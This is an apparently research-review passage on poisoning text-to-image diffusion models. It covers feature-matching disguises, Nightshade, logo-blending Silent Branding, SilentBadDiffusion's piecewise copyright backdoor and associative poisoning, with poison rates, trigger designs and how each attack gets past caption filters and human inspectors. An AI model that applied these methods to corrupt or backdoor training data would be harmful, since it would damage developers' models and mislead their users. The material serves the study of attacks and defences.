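The disguise $x_d$ should look like the base image $x_b$ but encode to nearly the same latent as the copyrighted image $x_c$. $D_1$ measures the visible difference between $x_d$ and $x_b$ by adding the $L_1$ loss, the absolute difference between pixel values, to a loss based on multi-scale SSIM, which compares images at several resolutions. $D_2$ is the straight-line distance between the latents of $x_d$ and $x_c$. A disguise must satisfy $D_1 \le \gamma_1$ and $D_2 \le \gamma_2$. Lu and colleagues chose these thresholds separately for each task.

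Here $D_1$ represents stealth, $D_2$ represents the payload, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between them. At $\alpha = 0$ appearance doesn't count, so the copyrighted image itself is a perfect solution and the disguise can resemble it. When Lu and colleagues used this setting to hide a letter "A" in photographs of a bottle, the letter was visible in the result. The bottle remained only because the search had started from the bottle photograph. When they started from a blank image or random noise, the bottle faded and the letter stayed.

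As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the best solution approaches the unaltered base image, which looks innocent but has no payload. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that at high $\alpha$ the copyrighted material was well hidden, but a model could fail to learn it.

It takes only a few lines to show that stealth and payload pull against each other at intermediate values too. Let $x_1$ be the best disguise at weight $\alpha_1$ and $x_2$ the best at a larger weight $\alpha_2$. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

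$$\alpha_1 D_1(x_1)+D_2(x_1) \le \alpha_1 D_1(x_2)+D_2(x_2)$$
$$\alpha_2 D_1(x_2)+D_2(x_2) \le \alpha_2 D_1(x_1)+D_2(x_1)$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)\,(D_1(x_2)-D_1(x_1)) \le 0$, so $D_1(x_2) \le D_1(x_1)$. The first line then gives $D_2(x_2) \ge D_2(x_1)$. Putting more weight on appearance therefore can't improve the match between the latents. The proof assumes the search finds the true optimum, which a gradient-based search can't guarantee. It also doesn't show how much a given gain in stealth weakens the payload, which depends on the encoder and the images.

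The objective does not include utility, so minimising it does not guarantee that the trained generator will still work well. The attacker has to test that separately.

The thresholds and weights for the three main tasks were as follows.

| Hidden target | Base image | Limit on $D_1$ (pixels) | Limit on $D_2$ (features) | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "A" added to photographs of a bottle | The same photographs without the letter | 0.05 | 0.35 | 8,000 |
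| Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* | A blurred copy of the painting with a sketched house on top | 0.08 | 0.26 | 4,000 |
| The style of *The Starry Night* | The same scene in a watercolour style | 0.03 | 0.33 | 2,000 |

If $D_1$ averages over pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 allows an average change of up to about 13 grey levels out of 255, and 0.08 allows about 20. Both are fairly loose compared with the 2 levels in the classifier attack.

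The base images already have a lot in common with the targets. For the letter, base and target are the same photograph apart from the letter. The *Sunflowers* disguises failed when the background behind the house was plain white instead of the blurred painting, and a curator might well be suspicious of a house drawn on a blurred painting. For the style task, Lu and colleagues also tried a random ImageNet photograph as the base, but the model picked up only part of the style and lost the structure of the target. So the experiments don't show that an attacker can hide any picture inside any other.

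### What the models learned from the disguises

Lu and colleagues first tested the disguises with textual inversion. This technique uses a few images to learn a vector that acts as a new word in the prompt and makes a frozen text-to-image model produce similar images. With a word learned from three or four disguises, the model produced the letter, sunflowers or the *Starry Night* style. Words learned from the base images alone did not produce this content, so it came from the optimisation and not from the blurred backgrounds.

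Textual inversion doesn't change the diffusion model, so the test shows that the latents of the disguises contain the target, but not that training a generator on the disguises would make it produce the target.

Even within this test, the software flips half of the images horizontally as a routine part of data preparation, and the disguises of harder content then worked poorly. Lu and colleagues improved these disguises by also requiring the flipped disguise to match the flipped target. This suggests that an attacker needs to anticipate any processing that comes before the encoder.

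They also used DreamBooth, which does alter the diffusion model by fine-tuning it on a few images of one subject. They made a disguise for each of five target pictures, and the fine-tuned model reproduced the subject. But the base images here were noisy versions of the targets, and the disguises made up the entire fine-tuning set. To check utility, they compared six images of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, generated before and after fine-tuning on one disguise. They saw no loss of quality, but didn't compute FID.

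Lu and colleagues' most realistic test mixed disguises with clean images. They took five portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset and added a red "A" to each. They then made disguises that looked unmarked but had encodings similar to those of the marked portraits. Twenty copies of each disguise went into a training set with 1,000 clean portraits, for a poison rate of 9%. They trained a latent diffusion model that could already generate such faces on this mixture. Of 20 images it generated afterwards, 3 showed the letter.

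Three out of 20 is 15%, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. A simple search for duplicates would also flag all 100 poisoned images. Lu and colleagues don't give a comparison run with the marked portraits left undisguised, which would have shown how much of the payload was lost to the disguise. They judged reproduction by eye in all these experiments and leave open how many disguises a large-scale training run would require.

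### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses feature matching to corrupt how a text-to-image model depicts a word. After a successful attack on "dog", a prompt for a dog might produce a cat. The model trains on pairs of images and captions. To a person, the poisoned image looks like a dog and matches its caption, but the image's encoded form, or latent, resembles that of a cat. The model therefore learns to connect the word "dog" with cat-like latents.

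Shan and colleagues argued that this could work even on huge datasets, because an attacker has to outweigh only the clean images of the chosen concept, and each concept accounts for a small part of the dataset. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images.

As a baseline, they used openly mislabelled pairs, such as a cat image captioned "dog". On a model they trained from scratch on one million pairs, 500 such pairs per concept gave a success rate of 82% according to human raters, and 1,000 gave 98%. But anyone who looks at such a pair can see the error.

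Nightshade replaces the cat with a slightly altered photograph $x$ of a dog. The attacker asks a text-to-image model for a typical picture of a cat, $x_a$, and then looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\big)$$

$F$ is the image encoder of a model that the attacker can access. The second term penalizes visible change, measured with LPIPS, only when it exceeds a perceptual budget $p$ of 0.07, and the penalty grows with the excess. Lu and colleagues' objective instead penalizes every visible change, however small.

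Real photographs of dogs vary widely, but the poisoned images push the model in a consistent direction because their targets are typical cats. Shan and colleagues credit much of the attack's strength to this consistency.

They tested 91 objects and 30 art styles on the model trained from scratch and on three existing ones (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd). The success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned images and over 84% with 200. To measure success, they used CLIP to sort the generated images into the 91 objects or 30 styles. Any image assigned to the wrong concept counted as a success, even if it didn't show the cat the attacker intended. CLIP also assigned up to 8% of the images from clean models to the wrong concept. In addition, 185 people rated how well images fitted their prompts.

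The number of poisoned images needed depends on the clean data. For the model trained from scratch, a 90% success rate required a number of poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. For the existing models, 100 to 200 poisoned images were enough, even though these models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept, 2% of which is nearly 20,000. So few were enough probably because the models were only continuing their training, on 100,000 new images. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic captions contain the word "dog". At that frequency, the new data would include only about 100 clean images with "dog" in the caption, so 100 poisoned images would match them in number.

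Shan and colleagues had people rate the generated images, but their main evaluation did not test whether people could spot the poisoned training images. Their evidence for visual stealth is the LPIPS budget and a few printed examples.

The Nightshade paper reports several automatic checks on the training data. A filter that scores how well a caption fits its image caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's, and it wrongly discarded 10% of clean pairs. Removing images with unusually high training loss also caught 47%, which left 159 of 300 poisoned images, still enough for the attack. Outlier detection on the training gradients caught fewer than 32%. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered the success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model also labelled poisoned dog images "dog". The attack's designers ran these tests themselves, so others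 might find better defences.

The damage also spread to related concepts, an effect Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. They poisoned single concepts in Stable Diffusion XL and measured the attack's success on other concepts, grouped by their distance from the poisoned concept in the model's text representation.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts per group | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
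|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

"Puppy" is at a distance of 1.9 from "dog", and "wolf" is at 6.2. A user therefore can't avoid the poison just by asking for a puppy. Some links go beyond similar words. After an attack on "fantasy art", prompts for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan also went wrong. The rates in the last row are no higher than those of clean models, so an attack on one concept leaves most of the generator's utility intact.

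Many attacks at once lower the generator's overall image quality. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each raised the FID of Stable Diffusion XL from 15.0 to 39.6. A model that outputs random noise scores 49.4. The 25,000 poisoned images would be a fifth of the training set if the clean part was again 100,000 images.

### Reproducing a target or corrupting a concept

Both attacks move an image's latent towards a target, but their results are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues' attack succeeds only if the generator reproduces recognisable content, while Nightshade succeeds with any picture that doesn't fit the prompt, which is much easier. When only 25 poisoned images were used, participants found just 40% of the supposedly correct pictures usable, and some of those pictures were incoherent, such as a dog with six legs.

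Nightshade also needs captions, because its payload is a wrong link between a word and an image. It has no direct counterpart for a generator trained on unlabelled portraits, though Lu and colleagues' method still works there to some extent.

A Nightshade attack is easy to notice once it succeeds, because anyone who asks the model for a dog will see that something is wrong. That is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not for someone who wants to discourage developers from using the images.

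### Nightshade as protection for artists

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade as a way to discourage developers from training on images without permission. Website owners can ask crawlers not to collect their images for training, but compliance is voluntary and hard to verify. If scraped images might damage a model, a developer has a reason to respect the request or buy a licence. The team released Nightshade as a free app and reports 250,000 downloads in the first five days. Ben Zhao, one of its creators, told a University of Chicago podcast that the aim was to give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

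Critics object that this is sabotage. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some people compare it to illegal hacking, and 80 Level reports that OpenAI has described artists' use of such tools as abuse. The team replied, in a statement quoted by DailyAI, that its goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training more expensive. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the expense comes from the threat of damage. The stronger defence is that developers can avoid the damage by not using the images, although this assumes they know which images came without permission.

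Other critics doubt that the protection works. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that simple processing such as upscaling was enough to bypass popular tools against style imitation. These included Glaze, an earlier program from the Nightshade team that tries to stop people from fine-tuning a model on one artist's work. The Glaze team responded with its own tests, in which the effect varied considerably between styles and artists, and said that version 2.1 protected better than earlier ones. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes a method that detects and removes the changes made by both Glaze and Nightshade.

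Nightshade's creators concede on their website, as quoted by The American Genius, that the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof", but argue that it can evolve. However, an artist can't update copies that someone has already downloaded. Shan and colleagues respond better to the problem of detection by arguing that a developer who finds and discards the poisoned images has done what the artist wanted. That argument fails if the developer can clean the images and train on them anyway.

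### Does the attacker need to know the encoder?

Lu and colleagues made their disguised images with the same encoder that the victim's model used, as did Shan and colleagues in their initial tests. An outsider often has to guess which encoder that is. Earlier work on classifiers faced the same problem. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature matching as reliable when the attacker knows the model, and identifies differences between feature extractors as the obstacle when the attacker doesn't. It proposes matching the target in several networks at once.

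Shan and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between models by creating the poisoned images with one model and training another on them. The table shows the success rates, as measured by CLIP, with 200 poisoned images per concept.

| Attacker's model | Trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
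| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

If an alteration didn't transfer at all, the poisoned image would be a correctly captioned photograph of a dog and do no harm. Even the lowest rate, 72%, is therefore good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact encoder. Transfer has limits, though. The caption filter missed most of the poisoned images, and Shan and colleagues suggest this was because the alterations hardly affected the filter's own image network, which was trained for a different task. The four generators in the table also all date from 2023 or earlier.

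Experiments by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) support the idea that the encoder is the weak point. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, they retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder to give similar latents for an image and slightly altered versions of it. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images, some poisoned with a version of Nightshade that limited the change per pixel to 8 of 255 levels instead of using LPIPS. The attack succeeded with the standard encoder even at low poison rates, but the model resisted it with the retrained encoder, even when the limit rose to 15 levels, which Lee and colleagues call clearly visible.

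Hardening the encoder barely changed the generator's quality. A generator trained on the new latents had an FID of 91.27, against 91.54 with the old ones, though both are poor scores from a short training run. A defender who can change the encoder therefore has an advantage over one who must inspect every image. An attacker with access to the hardened encoder could optimise against it directly, and might do better.

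*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) tested whether the diffusion network could be fooled directly during DreamBooth fine-tuning by bypassing the encoder and altering the latents. The attack was much less effective this way. So the extreme sensitivity that feature matching exploits seems to lie mainly in the encoder, and the diffusion network is far more robust.

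There is less evidence on newer generators, and most of it concerns images altered to resist editing or imitation. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested alterations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. It reports visible damage to the output but calls the result not yet conclusive. *BlurGuard* (2025) tested alterations made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, where they worked better than those made with PhotoGuard, an older method. Neither result shows how many poisoned training images would corrupt a concept in one of these models.

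*RAPID* (2026) is a defence against people who copy an image service by training on its outputs. It adapts Nightshade's objective as one of five baselines, using a surrogate encoder in place of the copier's own. The adaptation trains a decoder to alter every image the service produces, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a few poisoned images in a large training set.

A generator might be harder to poison this way if its encoder trains together with the diffusion model, as in *SpeeDiff*. The attacker would have no finished encoder to optimise against, and Shafahi and colleagues' single poisoned image failed once all the layers could adapt. Feature matching depends on poisoned images decoding into the wrong picture. If the joint training also penalises poor reconstructions, it would push the encoder to correct that error.

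## Can the payload be a visible detail that nobody notices?

Feature matching hides the payload in an image's latent, and a defender can find it by decoding the latent. An attacker can instead make the payload a visible but ordinary-looking part of the picture. The latent then matches the pixels, so decoding it reveals nothing new. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's encoder.

The main example is *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, CVPR 2025), which blends a logo into training images and leaves the captions unchanged. A text-to-image model fine-tuned on these images then draws the logo without any trigger.

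### Learning from repetition

Jang and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy shaped like the poop emoji. The pictures showed the toy in various places and styles, and their captions never mentioned it. When they asked the model for ordinary scenes, such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in all the images. They compare this to a known failure of fine-tuning on a few photographs of one subject, where the model also learns a background that recurs in them.

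A picture might show a dog, a beach and a toy while its caption mentions only the dog and the beach. If the toy appears unmentioned in pictures with many different captions, the simplest pattern for the model to learn is that pictures in general contain the toy. An ideal learner would then draw the toy as often as it appeared in the training images, whatever the prompt. If the captions named the toy, the model would probably learn to draw it only when a prompt names it.

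### How the logo gets into the pictures

Jang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company that wants people to see its new logo adds it to images in an attractive dataset and uploads the result to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. Users fine-tune their models on the dataset and get pictures of rucksacks that carry the logo. Jang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to prefer what they have seen before, and warn that the same method could spread hate symbols. Even a very high poison rate is feasible because this attacker publishes the whole dataset, whereas an outsider who can only slip images into somebody else's collection has much less control over that rate.

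An automated procedure makes the poisoned images in three stages:

- **Learning the logo.** The attacker fine-tunes an image generator on pictures of the logo, so that it can draw a logo it didn't know before.
- **Finding a natural place.** This generator lightly edits the original picture several times, and a detector records where a logo emerges. Jang and colleagues treat that spot as the most natural one, for instance the front of a bag.
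- **Blending it in.** The generator redraws only that spot, in the style of the surrounding picture, and then sharpens the logo's details.

The paper sets three conditions for success. Let $f_{\theta'}$ be the model fine-tuned on the poisoned images, $f_{\theta_o}$ the same model fine-tuned on the originals, $p$ any prompt, $L$ the logo, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ an image before and after poisoning:

$$\text{Detect}\big(f_{\theta'}(p), L\big) > \tau, \qquad D(x'_i, x_i) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta\text{Perf}\big(f_{\theta'}(p), f_{\theta_o}(p)\big) \approx 0$$

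The first condition, payload, requires a detector to find the logo in the output with a score above a threshold $\tau$. The second, stealth, uses PSNR, LPIPS or a CLIP-based score as the distance $D$. The third, utility, is rightly measured against a model fine-tuned on clean images, because that fine-tuning also changes a model.

The detector works in two steps. One network marks everything that looks like a logo, and another compares each marked region with reference pictures of $L$. The attacker also uses the detector to decide which poisoned images to keep, so every poisoned image contains a logo that software with the reference pictures can recognise. A defender who suspected a particular brand could run the same search, but most defenders won't know which logo to look for.

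### How often the logo came back

Jang and colleagues used eight invented logos and six real ones that Stable Diffusion XL couldn't draw beforehand, including those of Meta and NVIDIA. They took 3,000 images from a collection of 1.2 million Midjourney pictures as their large, high-quality dataset. To test style personalisation, where a user wants a model to imitate one artistic style, they used 78 tarot cards.

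The table shows, for Stable Diffusion XL, the share of 100 generated images in which the detector found the logo. The prompts were not in the training set and did not contain the word "logo". The two columns without a trigger are averages over the eight invented logos. In the last two columns, the attacker linked the logo to a common prompt phrase or to one kind of object.

| Poison rate | Midjourney images, no trigger | Tarot cards, no trigger | Midjourney images, "4K, high quality" | Midjourney images, "backpack" |
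|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the logo appeared about half as often as an ideal learner would have produced it. Even when every training image contained the logo, more than half of the outputs had no detectable logo. This falls well short of the first condition, that the logo appear under any prompt, but it might satisfy a company that wants exposure.

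The detector isn't perfect either. The supplement to *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) reports that human evaluators given a picture of the logo confirmed 85% of the detector's finds. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, also confirmed 85%. If the other 15% were false alarms, the 45% rate would fall to about 38%. The detector can also miss logos drawn in an unusual style, which would make the true rate higher.

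The rate seems to vary considerably between prompts. A separate test measured how many training epochs, or passes through the dataset, it took for the logo to appear in any of four images. At a poison rate of 25% on the Midjourney images, the average was 28. Yet the 10.5% in the table comes from models trained for only 20 epochs. The discrepancy is probably because the epoch test used a single prompt, about a backpack.

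A trigger makes the attack far more efficient. With the logo on backpacks only, a 5% poison rate worked slightly better than a 100% rate without a trigger. As with Nightshade, the attacker only has to outweigh the clean images of one concept. If only 150 of 3,000 images show a backpack and the attacker adds the logo to all 150, the poison rate is 5%, but every backpack image has the logo. The attacker doesn't have to change any captions, whereas the "4K, high quality" version adds that phrase to the captions of the poisoned images.

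The logo can also spread to a second model. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned new models on images that poisoned models had generated. In four trials, the logo appeared in 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% of the first model's outputs, and in 43%, 41%, 35% and 7% of the second's.

Poisoning hardly changed the model's utility. On the Midjourney images, the CLIP score for how well outputs match their prompts was 0.314 after fine-tuning on the originals and 0.313 after fine-tuning on poisoned images. On the tarot cards, similarity to the intended style went from 0.880 to 0.872. These scores barely reflect whether a logo appears, since a backpack with a logo still matches a prompt for a backpack. The project page for *Silent Branding Attack* also shows pairs of images that the clean and poisoned models generated from the same random seed, which differ little apart from the logo.

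### Did anyone notice the poisoned images?

As a baseline for stealth, Jang and colleagues pasted logos of similar size at random places in the images. Blending scored better than pasting on every measure.

| Measure | Midjourney, pasted | Midjourney, blended | Tarot, pasted | Tarot, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 20.59 dB | 24.81 dB | 18.68 dB | 21.17 dB |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.121 | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
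| CLIP similarity of the two images | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Change in CLIP match with the caption | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

A PSNR of 24.8 dB is low by the usual standards for invisible alterations, but PSNR is a poor measure of how noticeable a small logo is.

The human evaluation is more informative. Each participant saw 25 poisoned images, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals, one at a time. Participants acted as someone choosing images to train a model, and they knew that an attacker might have manipulated some. They accepted or rejected each image and gave a reason for every rejection. Jang and colleagues found that, in both datasets, participants rejected between 0.52% and 1.50% of the poisoned images as manipulated. The rates for the originals fell in the same range, so participants could barely distinguish the two. They easily spotted the pasted logos.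 Given the same instructions, GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the blended images (6.2%), but it wrongly rejected originals at a similar rate.

This is much better evidence of visual stealth than the printed examples for Nightshade or the poisoned traffic lights. Participants were looking for tampering and were shown the same logo 25 times. But the choice of pictures favoured the attack. Logos looked wrong in smooth scenes such as snowfields, so Jang and colleagues preferred visually complex Midjourney images and left out those where the insertion kept failing. A famous brand might also be easier to notice than the invented logos in the main experiments.

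Inspecting images one at a time also makes the attack harder to detect. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several images together and asked about the set, it could pick out the repeated pattern, and it then found the logo consistently in further images. An attacker can't easily avoid this repetition, because the poisoned model learns the logo from it.

### How far can the logo blend in?

Stealth and payload conflict in the blending stage. When the generator redraws a spot in the picture, it often distorts the logo. A vague emblem may look natural, but Jang and colleagues consider sharp details crucial if the model is to reproduce the logo, so they added the final refinement, which enlarges the area around the logo and redraws its details. When logos were pasted on without any blending, the model learned them but reproduced them prominently, like a watermark. So a model learns how a logo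 sits in a picture as well as its shape.

Gentler editing preserves more of the original picture but more often fails to produce a logo, so the attacker needs more attempts. Making the edit follow the original's layout as well as its style has the same effect. These observations don't measure how much less a model learns from a fainter logo.

Smaller logos are harder to notice, but they also give the model less to learn from. With an encoder that shrinks each side of an image by a factor of eight, a logo 32 pixels wide spans only four positions in the latent, so its fine lines are unlikely to survive.

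*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a different kind of attack. The attack hides a logo in a generated image by shifting the logo's pixels only two levels from the background. The logo becomes visible when the user passes the image to a separate editing model, which may draw it on a car or a handbag. In the version called "poison-based", the attacker fine-tunes a generator with additional loss terms and distributes the finished model, rather than poisoning a victim's training data. The logo appeared in 32.2% of this version's edited images on average.

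Sun and colleagues changed the training because ordinary fine-tuning didn't work. The faint logo contributed so little to the loss that the model either didn't learn it or turned it into a visible, unrealistic object. An attacker who controls only the data has to rely on ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning generally fails on faint logos, a logo has to be visible for a model to learn it, and the attacker's best disguise is to put it where a logo looks normal.

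### A picture in pieces

Silent Branding repeats one small detail. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, ICML 2024) presents SilentBadDiffusion, an attack meant to make a model reproduce an entire picture that no training image shows in full. The attacker owns the copyright to the picture and wants to sue the developer for copying it. Lu and colleagues hid such a picture in the latents of other images, whereas SilentBadDiffusion cuts it up and spreads the pieces over many images.

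A model that can interpret images first lists the picture's main elements and gives each a short phrase. For a cartoon character, these might be "smooth tail", "blue body" and "finned ears". The pictures in the experiments had nearly five elements on average. The attacker cuts out each element and has an image generator draw new pictures around it, with captions that contain the element's phrase. The new pictures look ordinary and match their captions. A model trained on them learns to associate each phrase with its element. The trigger is a prompt that lists all the phrases, and the model then combines the elements into something close to the original picture.

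Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *CopyrightShield* that diffusion models memorise where a feature is in the picture as well as what it looks like. When they rotated the repeated training images in the same way, the outputs rotated too. When they varied the direction but kept the caption the same, the model no longer memorised the feature. Each piece in the attack keeps its position, so the pieces fit together.

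Wang and colleagues measure resemblance with SSCD, a network that detects copied images. They count the attack as successful when an output scores above 0.5 against the protected picture, and as stealthy when the closest poisoned image resembles that picture less than the closest clean image does. On a set of Pokémon drawings, the closest poisoned image scored 0.44 on average and the closest clean one scored 0.49.

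Those scores are below 0.5, but not by much. Wang and colleagues justify the threshold with a pair of images that scored 0.47, taken from Getty Images' lawsuit against the developer of Stable Diffusion. A poisoned image at 0.44 is nearly as similar to the protected picture as those two images are to each other, so a court might not regard every piece as harmless. But an inspector who has never seen the protected picture has nothing to compare the pieces with.

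The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 target pictures per setting and 100 outputs for each. The table gives the average share of outputs that counted as copies when the model received the trigger.

| Protected picture | Clean training images | Poison rate | Copies among outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon drawing | 842 Pokémon drawings | 5% | 9.1% |
| Pokémon drawing | 842 Pokémon drawings | 10% | 32.9% |
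| Pokémon drawing | 842 Pokémon drawings | 15% | 37.3% |
| Midjourney image | 3,000 web images | 5% | 17.1% |
| Midjourney image | 3,000 web images | 10% | 47.6% |
| Midjourney image | 3,000 web images | 15% | 55.2% |
| Midjourney image | 5,000 web images | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| Midjourney image | 10,000 web images | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| Midjourney image | 30,000 web images | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| Midjourney image | 60,000 web images | 0.20% | 1.1% |

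In the last four rows, the attacker always used about 118 poisoned images, and copies became rarer as the share of clean images grew. The paper's abstract highlights the poison rate of 0.20%, at which about one output in 90 was a copy. That rate would be useless for advertising, but a copyright owner who can keep generating images until one is close enough may need only one copy.

In a control test, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 didn't reproduce a protected picture even with prompts that another program had optimised for that purpose, which supports the claim that the poison was responsible. Giving the model practice at assembling pieces also helped. When Wang and colleagues added the pieces of six other, unprotected pictures to the training set, the success rate for Pokémon drawings rose from 32.9% to 66.3%.

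Wang and colleagues found similar FID and CLIP scores after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned data. The FID comparison for Pokémon used only 1,000 prompts, too few for a reliable score. The scores didn't drop much, which is good for the attacker, but small losses could have gone unnoticed.

Unlike Silent Branding without a trigger, SilentBadDiffusion also needs control over captions. Large datasets often list web addresses for images, so an attacker can buy an expired address and host a different picture there. Wang and colleagues concede that changing the captions is harder, because developers may have downloaded them already. A developer who replaced all captions with machine-written ones would probably break many of the links between phrases and pieces.

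Guo and colleagues tested whether a defender can trace the pieces. Their method starts from an output that copies the protected picture and searches for training images that influenced the matching regions. At its best setting, it found 54–60% of the poisoned images, and 69–89% of the images it flagged were poisoned. But the method helps only after the defender has found an infringing output.

### Are stronger models easier to poison?

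Wang and colleagues make the general claim in their paper's title that stronger diffusion models are easier to attack. They reason that the attack depends on combining several elements from one prompt, which stronger models do better. They tested five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poison rate of 10%.

| Version | Copies, Pokémon drawings | Copies, Midjourney images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
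| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The success rate rises at every step from version 1.1 to 1.4 on both datasets, which supports the claim, but falls slightly with version 1.5. Wang and colleagues reply that 1.5 isn't really stronger than 1.4, citing an independent evaluation that rated it marginally lower. That is consistent with their argument, but the last three versions are so close together that the differences may be chance. All five are also stages in the training of one early model family, so the experiment compares amounts of training rather than different designs.

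Jang and colleagues later put logos into three models, using every training image as a carrier. FLUX, the newest of the three, produced the logo least often on both datasets, so these results don't show the same pattern as the earlier ones.

| Model | Logo rate, Midjourney images | Logo rate, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.0% | 39.7% |
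| FLUX | 23.9% | 33.9% |

Jang and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the models differ in architecture and resolution. But they observe that the logo looks clearer and more natural in FLUX's pictures. A stronger model might therefore produce the payload less often but more convincingly.

The two attacks also depend on different abilities. SilentBadDiffusion needs a model that follows a long prompt and assembles its parts, so the attacker could well benefit as models get better at following prompts. The logo attack without a trigger works only if the model adds something that isn't in the prompt, which might happen less often as models follow prompts more closely. Neither paper tests this explanation.

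## Can a training set be poisoned without altering any image?

In the associative poisoning of Mohus and colleagues, the attacker replaces some of the real images in a training set with other real images. The replacements are chosen so that two features occur together more or less often than before, while each feature on its own stays exactly as common as it was. By contrast, Jang and colleagues had to edit photographs to plant their logo, and SilentBadDiffusion needs newly generated pictures.

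The payload is the changed link between the features. A single output doesn't reveal it, because a picture of a man with high cheekbones is ordinary. It appears only in statistics over many outputs, so it matters most to people who use a generator to produce data. Mohus and colleagues mention an attacker who ties a medical diagnosis to one gender. A classifier trained on the synthetic images could then learn the false link.

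### How the swap works

Two features, A and B, divide the training set into four groups: images with both, only A, only B, or neither. The attacker picks a share $\varepsilon$ of the training set and replaces that many only-A images with images that have both features. The attacker also replaces the same number of only-B images with images that have neither.

| | B present | B absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
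| **A present** | $P_{11}+\varepsilon$ | $P_{10}-\varepsilon$ | $P_{1\cdot}$ |
| **A absent** | $P_{01}-\varepsilon$ | $P_{00}+\varepsilon$ | $P_{0\cdot}$ |
| **Total** | $P_{\cdot1}$ | $P_{\cdot0}$ | 1 |

$\varepsilon$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus in every row and column, so the totals don't change. The attacker can weaken a link instead of strengthening it by making the same replacements in reverse.

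Mohus and colleagues measure the link in two ways. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no features:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{P_{11}P_{00}-P_{10}P_{01}}{\sqrt{P_{1\cdot}P_{0\cdot}P_{\cdot1}P_{\cdot0}}}$$

It is 1 when the features always occur together, −1 when every image has exactly one of them, and 0 when they are independent. The denominator contains only totals, so the swap leaves it alone. The new numerator is

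$$(P_{11}+\varepsilon)(P_{00}+\varepsilon)-(P_{10}-\varepsilon)(P_{01}-\varepsilon) = P_{11}P_{00}-P_{10}P_{01}+\varepsilon,$$

because the $\varepsilon^2$ terms cancel and the four shares add up to 1. The MCC therefore rises in proportion to the number of images replaced.

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one feature reveals about the other:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{i\cdot}P_{\cdot j}}$$

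Mutual information (MI) is zero when two features are independent and positive when they occur together either more or less often than chance. If A and B occur together less often than chance in the clean data, swaps that pair them more often first lower the MI to zero and then raise it.

### High cheekbones and men in CelebA

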